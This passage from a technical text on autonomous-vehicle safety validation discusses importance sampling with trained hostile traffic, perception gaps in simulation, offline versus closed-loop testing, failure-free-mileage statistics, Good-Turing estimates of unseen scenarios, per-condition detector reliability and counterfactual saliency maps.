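Suppose a hard cut-in happens in one of 10,000 drives and the car crashes in one of 100 such cases. The true crash rate from hard cut-ins is then one in a million drives, so testers who simulated ordinary traffic would need a million drives, on average, to see one such crash. If they instead put a hard cut-in into half of all simulations, they weight each of those simulations by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Among 10,000 simulations, about 5,000 contain a hard cut-in and about 50 of those end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

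The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every drive that can occur in traffic and end in a crash. If q leaves out motorcycles, the estimate omits all motorcycle crashes, however many simulations the testers run. The testers also need to know P. If the simulator's traffic brakes less sharply than real traffic, the calculation gives a precise crash rate for the simulated traffic rather than for real traffic.

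### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Researchers can choose a good q by hand for one cut-in, but not for a long drive among many vehicles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. Every tenth of a second, the network sets the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other vehicles behave as drivers did in large sets of recordings. Because the researchers know every probability, they can calculate the weight of each drive.

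Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and tried to cause crashes. Crashes are so rare that the informative moments were far outnumbered by uneventful ones. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every moment at which the other vehicles' actions could hardly affect the risk of a crash, and joined the remaining moments together. This discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes. They also proved that, in theory, removing moments that make no difference to the risk does not bias the learning.

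The experiments also showed how the condition on q can fail. When the network was trained only on traffic that it controlled, the estimated crash rate was too low. If such a network fails to identify a manoeuvre that leads to crashes, it never selects that manoeuvre, so the training data never include those crashes. The researchers instead gathered the training data with a fixed rule that selected a hostile manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

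On a simulated two-lane motorway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per 400-metre drive. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 drives on average to estimate the natural rate to within 30 per cent, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million otherwise required. At a simulated roundabout, they needed about 2,400 times fewer.

They then tested a real Lincoln MKZ on two tracks in Michigan, with virtual vehicles around it. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. They had simplified the traffic model for these tests. The simulator also sent the car the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the result is a crash rate for the planner and doesn't account for errors in perception.

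### What a perfect object list hides

Many searches work this way because sensor simulation is slow. The simulator already holds the position of every object and can pass the list straight to the planner. With π for the planner and the earlier symbols for the scenario's parameters (s), its other appearance (a), the making of sensor data (R) and the perception network (f), the two kinds of test compute different things:

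with a perfect object list: action = π(s)

with perception in the loop: action = π(f(R(s, a)))

The first line does not include the network f, so no choice of s can make f fail. In the case of the pedestrian against low sun, a search could lower the sun and whiten her coat, but however long it ran, the list would still contain her exact position and the car would brake every time.

The cut-in results from *SimFusion* are consistent with this. The simple simulator gave the driving software the true positions of all objects, and the search found no failures in 3,675 tests. With the detailed simulator, the software had to detect the other car from simulated lidar data, and the search found failures in about 40 per cent of tests. The comparison does not isolate the effect of perception, because the detailed simulator also modelled the car's motion more realistically.

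Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, isolated the effect of perception using a small model car on an indoor track. The car detected obstacles by grouping lidar points with a fixed rule, without a neural network. On the harder of two obstacle layouts, the physical car failed in 4 of 8 runs and the simulated car in none. When the researchers gave both planners the true positions of the obstacles, neither car failed in 8 runs. The failures had come from perception, and the simulated lidar data had been too clean to cause them.

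Testers can use fewer resources by deliberately corrupting the object list. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a search that distorts objects' true positions and speeds before the planner receives them, with a language model adapting the distortions to each scenario. Such a search can show how large an error the planner tolerates. It might well have exposed Uber's rule of discarding an object's history whenever its label changed, if the testers had also varied the labels. It cannot show which errors a particular network makes or what triggers them, because the testers supply the errors.

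### Offline tests and tests in the driving loop

Developers can also test a network without simulated driving, by running it on stored images and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. These offline tests are fast enough to repeat after every retraining. In an online test, the network's output steers the car, and the car's new position determines the next image.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online testing on three networks that turn camera images directly into steering angles. They ran 90 simulated scenarios with each network. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

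| Network | Both passed | Both failed | Passed offline only | Passed online only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The tests disagreed in 152 of 270 cases, and in 150 of these only the offline test passed. In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Small errors add up when the car acts on them. A car that points 2 degrees off course at 30 kilometres per hour moves sideways by about 29 centimetres every second. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which an offline test would be enough. They found none in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71 per cent.

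The three networks are old and weak by present standards, and all of them failed most online tests. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for recent end-to-end models. The traditional offline measure is the distance between the path a model plans and the path a human driver took. Across seven models, this distance had no significant correlation with how well they drove in simulation. A newer score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, checks whether the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight models, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking in simulated driving, where 1 would mean the same order.

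This is an improvement for developers who want to know which of two models drives better, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The simulated driving score deducts points for driving too slowly as well as for collisions, and progress was its best single predictor, at 0.83. The offline check for collisions reached only 0.45. SafeDrive did best on that check but fell from third place offline to fifth in simulated driving because it drove so cautiously.

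Some disagreement between offline and online tests is unavoidable. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an offline test puts the model into situations a human driver got into, whereas an online test puts it into situations it got into itself. Recordings of human driving contain few images from a car that has drifted halfway out of its lane.

### From the simulator to a physical car

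Results from an online test in simulation can still differ from results on the road. If the simulator misses failures that would happen on the road, it creates false confidence, and if it produces failures that would never happen there, engineers waste time on them. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco found both problems in tests with a model car. Besides the lidar-based system, they tested a network that steered directly from camera images. They also tried two setups that mixed simulation with physical driving. In one, the physical car moved but received only simulated sensor data, and in the other, they inserted virtual obstacles into its real sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed.

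| System and track | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Physical car, virtual obstacles in real sensor data | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-based, harder layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, harder layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the camera network, the simulation produced too many failures in one room and too few in the other, so a developer could not correct for the error just by applying a stricter standard. When the input was real sensor data with only the obstacles simulated, the number of failures matched the physical test in every case.

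The numbers of runs are small, and tests of a model car driving indoors at walking pace are weak evidence of how a full-sized car would behave in rain. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality, 76 of which used full-sized vehicles. Most aimed to reduce the difference. The studies measured the accuracy of the sensor data, the car's motion, the behaviour of the driving software or the safety of the outcome, but only 61 combined at least two of these and only three combined all four. The review could not establish how many studies had traced a flaw in the sensor data through to a changed test result.

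It calls for collections of tests that researchers run both in simulation and physically. They would report every combination of pass and fail, and keep routine scenarios separate from those close to the pass mark. Developers could then see how often the simulated and physical results differ, and which test passes when they do. It also warns that two simulators may give the same result and both fail to match what happens on the road.

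### Neural rendering and generated worlds

Real sensor data worked well on the model car, which suggests building simulators from recordings. Conventional simulators draw images from 3D models made by artists and engineers. In neural rendering, developers fit a model to the recordings of one drive and use it to calculate what the sensors would have recorded from a slightly different position. Unlike a plain recording, the scene can then respond to what the new driving software does. A search can also move the vehicles in the scene while keeping the original reflections and dirt on the road.

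The rendered images are most reliable close to the recorded path. If the simulated car swerves into the next lane, the renderer has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded. A search for failures produces swerves and hard braking, so it tends to require images from viewpoints where the renderer has the least data.

A generative world model is a neural network trained on recordings of many drives that produces new sensor data, frame by frame, in response to the car's actions. It can create scenes that nobody recorded, such as a pedestrian in a pale coat against low sun. Because such scenes are rare in its training data, it may render the pedestrian more clearly than a real camera would, which would make the test too easy. It may also make her flicker or change shape, so that the perception system misses her in the test when it would have detected her on the road. The generated scenes also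 do not occur as often as they would in real traffic, so testers cannot use them to estimate a crash rate unless they can calculate importance-sampling weights to correct for the difference.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues treat the output of both methods as synthetic, even though the models learned from real measurements, and note that better-looking images may not change how the driving software behaves. The network that receives an image also affects whether the image is good enough. Before their main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences from a conventional simulator with similar real ones. For two of their networks, the average steering error differed by less than 2.5 degrees in more than 95 per cent of the pairs. For Chauffeur, the figure was only 66 per cent, and it did worse on the simulated images in all the other pairs, possibly because it relied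 too heavily on the texture of real ones.

Developers can make the same check on a neural renderer by recreating the recorded images from their original positions and comparing the network's outputs on the real and recreated versions. A scene invented by a world model has no real image to compare. Even identical outputs do not show that the network relied on the same features in both images.

### When a search finds nothing

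The simple simulator in *SimFusion* produced no failures in 3,675 cut-ins. A team that had run only that simulator might have wrongly concluded that the car handles cut-ins safely.

When a search finds no failure, the result holds only for the method, score, simulator and computing time used. The search may have missed a failure because the score led away from it, as the time to collision did in the cut-in example. The surrogate model may have predicted a pass where the simulator would have shown a crash. The simulator may omit perception, or include it but render pedestrians too clearly. The failure may also require a condition that is not among the parameters. More computing time will not help if any of these is the reason.

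Testers also cannot derive a failure rate from the number of tests. If they draw 3,675 drives at random from real traffic and none fails, they can calculate an upper limit for the failure rate. A genetic search does not draw at random, because each test depends on the ones before it, and it may have run most of its tests in one small region of the parameter space.

Testers can check whether a search can detect a particular kind of weakness by planting one. For example, they can make the driving software ignore every pedestrian seen against a sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon, then run the search without directing it to those conditions. If the search misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that they don't exist. Finding it gives testers more reason to trust a search that reports no failures in low sun. They still can't rely on the search to reveal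 failures caused by a photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van, unless the simulator can include such a photograph.

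## What a test campaign says about the remaining risk

Developers must combine test results with how often each scenario occurs on the road before they can compare the remaining risk with their acceptance criteria.

### The probability of failure per scenario

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, measure risk as the probability that the car fails in one scenario drawn at random from actual driving. If P(x) is the operational distribution, meaning how often each concrete scenario x occurs within the ODD, this probability is

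q = ∫ I(x) · P(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the car fails in x and 0 if it does not. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event that the assessor chooses in advance. Nobody can run every concrete scenario, so testers divide them into logical scenarios and add up the results:

q = Σ w_i · q_i

Here w_i is the share of actual driving that belongs to logical scenario i, and q_i is the probability that the car fails in that scenario. In this invented example, a failure is a collision or a near miss.

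| Logical scenario | Share of driving, w | Failure probability, q | Contribution, w · q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 0.900 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| Pedestrian crosses in ordinary light | 0.099 | 0.00001 | 0.00000099 |
| Pedestrian crosses against low sun | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0000119 |

The car fails about once in 84,000 scenarios, and the rarest row accounts for 84 per cent of the failures. Suppose the developers took the shares from summer recordings, but low sun is three times as common over a whole year, with a share of 0.003. If the share of ordinary light falls to 0.097 to compensate, the total failure rate rises to 0.0000319, or one failure in 31,000 scenarios. The risk is then 2.7 times as high as the developers thought, although every test result was correct. Moving the same 0.002 from the first row to the second would change the total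 by only about 0.15 per cent.

The shares of rare scenarios matter most but are hard to estimate, because each of these scenarios appears only a few times in any set of recordings. Shares also change as cities open new roads and dig up old ones, and Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list keeping them up to date as an unsolved problem. If a search algorithm picked the dangerous cases within a row, the fraction of failed tests overestimates the failure probability q_i until testers correct it by importance sampling. The formula does not include coverage.

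### How many miles without a failure

Driving on public roads avoids the problem of the shares, because scenarios turn up there as often as they really occur. Suppose the car fails with the same probability r in every mile, independently of what happened in other miles. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − r)^n. Testers look for the distance at which a car with failure rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

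(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. It applies to scenarios as well as miles. If the 3,675 cut-ins without a failure in *SimFusion*'s simple simulator had been random draws from real traffic, they would have supported a claim that the failure rate is at most about one in 1,200 cut-ins.

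In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died there, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car does no worse, its makers would need

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

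This distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises it to about 435 million miles. Developers who want to measure the fatality rate, or to show that it is lower than the human rate, have to drive much further.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
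| Measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a car that is 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row grows as the car's death rate gets closer to the human rate. It is 215 billion miles when the car's rate is 5 per cent lower.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a car with a higher death rate than the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being as safe as a human driver, because that chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. The 95 per cent level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent for vehicle components, and using that level here would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million.

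### What fleets have driven since

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive far enough to prove its cars safe before releasing them. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Google's project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On 29 October, the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), quoted the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, as saying that the total had passed 300 million. The fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

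Waymo has now driven that distance, but it did so after release, with paying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about proof before release still holds.

Passing 275 million miles does not by itself establish the claim about deaths either. The calculation requires that nobody died, and Waymo's published comparison does not separate deaths from serious injuries. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but Waymo's miles come from successive software versions in five metropolitan areas. Atlanta contributed 8.6 million miles. Even if nobody died there, those miles alone could rule out only a rate above about 35 deaths per 100 million miles, 32 times the national figure. An assessor can add the miles from Phoenix only if there are grounds to believe that a car that is safe in Phoenix is also safe in Atlanta.

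The human fatality rate is also a poor match, because it covers motorways, lorries and motorcycles and changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Comparisons of crash and injury rates need far fewer miles and are best discussed with the record of failures on the road.

### Ultra-high reliability

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could provide enough confidence in them. They called such requirements "ultra-high reliability". One example is the aviation limit of one potentially catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this limit by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock.

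The same limit applies to cars if their makers aim well beyond human performance. A fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate per mile is one hundredth that of human drivers. At 200 million miles a year, that would take 137 years.

A long record without failures is also weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then observes 300 million miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives only about a 50% chance that the next 300 million miles will also pass without one.

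The limit applies when operating experience is the only evidence about the system. Engineers can certify aircraft without flying them for billions of hours because they also rely on knowledge of the design, such as calculations of how parts wear out and proofs that software meets its specification.

### What an assessor may assume beforehand

Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. The assessor expresses her beliefs before the test about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution over all possible failure rates, and when the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior.

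Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. She states her confidence b that the car already meets an ambitious goal g. She also states the lowest failure rate the car could have, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that leaves her least confident after the test.

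For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to describe. It puts probability b on a rate of exactly g, and all the rest just above the rate r that she wants to rule out. A car slightly worse than r is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect, because it is the most likely to produce a clean record. To reach confidence C that the rate is below r, she needs

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) · (1 − b)/b ] / (r − g)

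failure-free miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues set g a hundred times below the human death rate and r at the human rate. With b = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75 and the distance is 69 million miles. With b = 0.1, it is ln 171 ≈ 5.14 and the distance is 476 million miles. The standard calculation, with its 275 million, lies in between.

The 407-million-mile difference between a strong and a weak prior is more than Waymo's whole fleet had driven by October 2026. If developers know how a system works, that knowledge can therefore replace a great deal of driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come partly from a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. For an opaque perception network, developers would have to rely mostly on earlier tests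 and simulations, which have gaps, so 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold improvement would be hard to defend.

A strong prior can also make the developer's case harder to prove. To claim a rate 20 per cent better than the human one after 43 deaths, the standard calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion. A car that met the goal g would cause about 0.5 deaths on average in those 5 billion miles, so 43 deaths leave almost no support for the prior belief that allowed a shorter test. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a rate below g, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low.

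The method also applies to a new software version or a new city. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. If she is 99 per cent sure, B needs 19 million miles of its own, and if she is 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million. The 170 million figure is higher than A's because the assessor no longer relies on a direct belief that the goal is met, only on her belief about how B compares with A. Such comparisons are difficult for a retrained network because it may fail in different situations than before.

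Both calculations still treat every mile as an independent trial with the same probability of failure. Failures may come in clusters, since a car that misses one pedestrian against low sun is likely to miss the next one on the same street. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop the assumption of independence and let the probability of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

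### Random tests against chosen ones

So far we have assumed that the car doesn't change during testing. In practice, developers fix the problems they find, and they want to know which kind of testing produces the safest car. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapted a model to answer that question from 1990s research on ordinary software.

In its simplest form, the car has a single weakness that makes it fail with probability q in a random scenario. If any test reveals the weakness, the developers remove it completely and the failure probability falls to zero. If all t tests miss it, the probability stays at q. With tests drawn at random from real traffic, the expected failure probability afterwards is

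q · (1 − q)^t

With scenario-based testing, each test has some other probability d of revealing the weakness, and the expected value is

q · (1 − d)^t

The table gives the results for q = 0.0001 and 10,000 tests.

| Tests | Chance that one test reveals the weakness | Chance that all tests miss it | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0001 | 37% | 0.000037 |
| Scenario-based, well aimed | 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.0000000045 |
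| Scenario-based, badly aimed | 0.00001 | 90% | 0.000090 |

Well-aimed tests leave about 8,000 times less risk than random ones, while badly aimed tests leave 2.5 times as much. Aimed tests leave less risk than random ones only if d is greater than q, and testers cannot know d for a weakness they have not found yet.

Even a carefully built scenario library can be badly aimed. If the network handles reflections poorly, a library of elaborate traffic manoeuvres against clean backgrounds might almost never reveal the weakness, and if the tests replaced the network's output with a perfect object list, d would be exactly zero. Random driving in real traffic would encounter reflections as often as passengers do.

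Scenario-based testing is better than random testing at finding weaknesses confined to rare situations, but worse at finding weaknesses that seldom cause failures in common ones. Suppose testers run 100 tests in each of 100 logical scenarios, and the car has a weakness in only one of them. If that scenario makes up 0.1 per cent of driving and the car fails in one in ten cases of it, the 100 tests will almost certainly reveal the weakness, whereas 10,000 random tests would include only about ten of that scenario. If the scenario instead makes up 20 per cent of driving and the car fails in one in 2,000 cases of it, the 100 tests will miss the weakness 95 per cent of the time. Random testing would include about 2,000 tests of that scenario and miss the weakness only 37 per cent of the time.

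The assumption that repairs are perfect suits ordinary software better than neural networks, because retraining may remove only part of a weakness or create a new one.

### More failures found, little risk removed

The number of problems a campaign uncovers is a poor measure of how much safer the car has become. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite an old study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing ten such bugs prevents one failure every 500 years, while removing a single bug that causes a failure every five years prevents a hundred times as many.

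A search for failures can easily fill its list with very rare ones, since it counts every failure, however unlikely the scenario. *SafePlanner*'s 520 hazardous behaviours came from 15 causes, but neither number measures how often any of them would occur in a real city. Such a search may still be worth running, because a failure that would occur once in 5,000 years in one car would occur about once a week in a fleet of 260,000, and that matters if it kills someone each time. To rank the causes, however, developers need the operational distribution.

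### Kinds of scenario that nobody has met yet

The weighted sum at the start of this section had three rows, and it is correct only if those rows include everything that happens on the road. There is a way to estimate how much is missing. It goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. After n random observations, of which N₁ belong to kinds seen exactly once, the probability that the next observation belongs to a new kind is approximately

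N₁ / n

Suppose test drivers log 2,000 situations in which the car behaved dangerously, sort them by triggering condition, and find 120 conditions that occur only once. The probability that the next dangerous situation involves a condition not on the list is then about 120 / 2,000, or 6 per cent. If the car gets into a dangerous situation every 5,000 miles, a new triggering condition turns up about every 83,000 miles.

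This works because, if we removed one of the 2,000 entries at random, its condition would be missing from the other 1,999 only if it had occurred exactly once. That is true of 120 entries.

The estimate is one of the few ways to quantify Area 3, ISO's unknown hazardous scenarios, but the observations must be drawn at random from the traffic the car will face, so a log from Phoenix cannot show how many kinds of trouble snow causes. The estimate also includes only situations that somebody noticed, and it depends on how finely people sort those situations into kinds. If "pedestrian in glare" is one kind, it may appear 30 times in the log. If the pedestrian's coat, the wetness of the road and the angle of the sun also count, each of those 30 entries may be its own kind, and the estimate goes up. Nobody knows which way of sorting matches what a perception network responds to.

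The estimate also shows whether fixing problems one at a time can succeed. Two hypothetical cars each get into a dangerous situation once every 10,000 miles. The first has ten weaknesses that each appear once every 100,000 miles, while the second has 10,000 weaknesses that each appear once every 100 million miles. Each car drives 10 million miles, and the developers then permanently fix every weakness they have seen.

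Each of the first car's weaknesses shows up about 100 times, and the developers remove them all. The second car also gets into about 1,000 dangerous situations, but these involve about 950 different weaknesses. After the developers fix all 950, 9,050 weaknesses remain, and the car still gets into a dangerous situation once every 11,000 miles. The developers could have seen from the log that many weaknesses remained, because about 900 of its 1,000 entries were the only ones of their kind. Halving the second car's original risk by this method takes 69 million miles of driving and about 5,000 repairs, and reducing it by 90 per cent takes 230 million miles.

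Engineers call such a large collection of individually rare problems a long tail. The example is pessimistic in ignoring that training a network on one unusual object may also help it with similar ones. It also makes the optimistic assumptions that no repair creates a new weakness and that no new kinds of objects appear. Measures that don't require anyone to identify each problem first, such as fitting a lidar or driving more slowly, can reduce many rare dangers at once.

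### When simulated tests can stand in for road tests

Simulated miles are cheap, so a developer might hope to collect the missing hundreds of millions on a computer. This would work if the car failed as often in random simulated scenarios as on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a test of that condition, which they call risk estimation fidelity. If q̂_s and q̂_r are the failure probabilities estimated from simulation and from the road, the simulator passes when

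Pr(|q̂_s − q̂_r| < ε) > 1 − α

for a tolerance ε and a small error probability α that the assessor sets in advance.

Their invented example counts a near miss as a failure. The car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 in simulation, or 2.25 per cent. The difference of 1.15 percentage points is within the tolerance of 2 points, but both estimates are uncertain. The variance of each estimate q̂ is q̂(1 − q̂) divided by the number of tests, so the standard error of the difference is 0.88 points. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability that the difference stays within the tolerance is 0.83, below the 0.95 required to accept the simulator.

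The developers then run 2,000 more simulations, bringing the total to 102 near misses in 4,000 runs and raising the probability to 0.91. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of road tests. Finally, they improve the simulator, count 58 near misses in 2,000 new runs, and pass with a probability just over 0.95.

The developers then run 50,000 simulations and estimate a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.69 to 2.98. This interval applies only to the simulator. Because the developers have accepted a difference of up to 2 percentage points between simulation and road, the rate on the road could be below 1 per cent or above 4. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that two estimates can agree even when the failures behind them are quite different. For example, a simulator could pass even if the car nearly hits only cyclists in simulation and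 only pedestrians on the road.

The test is unreliable for rare events. If the developers count crashes instead of near misses, they will probably see none in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones. Both estimates and their calculated variances are then zero, and the simulator appears to match the road perfectly. Yet a car with a terrible record of one crash per 1,000 scenarios has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 without a crash. The normal distribution does not apply to such small counts, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out. They want to replace the test with a Bayesian version that also accounts for how well the simulator's physical models are built. Until then, agreement on near misses is indirect evidence about crashes, and it helps only if near misses and crashes have the same causes.

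### One detector in many situations

Developers can also apply statistics to the perception network alone, where failures are far more common than crashes. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) presents a method for estimating how well a network performs in each situation. The method divides the ODD by conditions such as weather and time of day and keeps a separate record for every combination. The data can come from test sets or from shadow mode, in which the network runs in a car on the road without influencing the driving.

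For each situation, the method counts h people detected and m people missed. In its standard setting, the estimated share detected is

(h + 1) / (h + m + 2)

and the uncertainty is 2 / (h + m + 2), which is 1 before any data arrive and shrinks towards 0 as they accumulate. If the system cannot tell which situation it is in, it splits the observation. A miss under conditions that are 80 per cent likely to be rain counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

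Herd and colleagues tried this on a current object detector, YOLOv12, with street images from a large American dataset. The table shows the results for detecting people.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
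| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 0.653 looks very certain, but it does not reveal the results in fog, because 22 people among nearly 25,000 are too few to noticeably change the average. When the method combines all the situations, it gives the same 0.653 with 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for how little data some of them have. A developer could respond by keeping the car out of fog at dawn or by recording more images in those conditions.

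The 0.25 varies between 0.22 and 0.28 depending on the method's starting assumption. The calculation also treats the 22 people as independent trials, although several may have stood in the same image. Successive frames are even more clearly dependent. If a network misses 35 per cent of people and each frame were a separate trial, the chance of missing someone in 30 frames in a row would be about 2 in 100 trillion. But whatever hides a person in the first frame usually hides them in the next, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these numbers alone. The numbers also give a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

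Defining situations more finely would help, but each new condition multiplies the number of situations and leaves less data in each. One situation in the dataset, trucks on a foggy night, contained a single truck, which the detector missed. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the combined estimate does not account for conditions that nobody has met or thought of, and that failures may cluster within a situation, for example around dark clothing at night. The pedestrian in the pale coat would probably count under "clear, daytime". That situation has 4,242 observations and an uncertainty of 0.0005, and its figures would barely change if the detector missed every person who stood in front of a low sun.

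## What looking inside the network can add

Counting hits and misses gives a detection rate only for the kinds of image testers have collected. The reviewer of the simple braking controller could also predict how it would behave in untested cases, because she could read its code. Several research groups are trying to gain some of the same knowledge of how driving networks work by examining their internals. How much progress they have made depends on what "understanding" a network means.

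### Four degrees of understanding

The table applies four meanings, from weak to strong, to the invented case of the pedestrian against low sun.

| What the engineer has | What she might learn | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| A map of the image regions that matter | The score depends on pixels around the woman's legs | Whether their shape, colour or contrast matters |
| The concepts involved | The score depends more on the kerb than on the person | Whether the same holds in another street |
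| A proof for a range of inputs | The score stays above 0.5 at every strength of glare between two given images | Why it does, and what happens outside the range |
| A full causal account | Which internal steps turn the pixels into a score | Little that matters, if the account is correct and short enough to follow |

Methods for the first two rows are usually called "explainable AI". A map suggests a reason for the network's output but guarantees nothing. A proof is stronger because it covers images nobody has taken, though it doesn't explain the output.

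### Which pixels change the answer

The simplest maps, called gradient saliency maps, show how much the network's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Computing one resembles a training step, but the gradient is taken with respect to the image's pixels instead of the network's parameters, which stay fixed.

A counterfactual map shows where a picture would have to change for the output to shift by a set amount. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, computed such maps for three driving networks. For a steering network, the software takes an image x, on which the network outputs the steering value s(x), and sets a target 0.1 away from that value. It then adjusts the pixels step by step to find an altered image x′ that makes this sum small:

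J(x′) = (s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

The first term pulls the steering towards the target. The second, with weight w, keeps the changes small, and the third, with weight λ, penalises speckled changes. After 80 steps, the software picks the version that differs least from the original among those that achieved at least 80 per cent of the intended shift. The map M is the size of the change at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. If the software had to alter the right-hand lane line but not the sky, the map is bright along the line and dark in the sky. One map takes about a second to compute on a data-centre processor.

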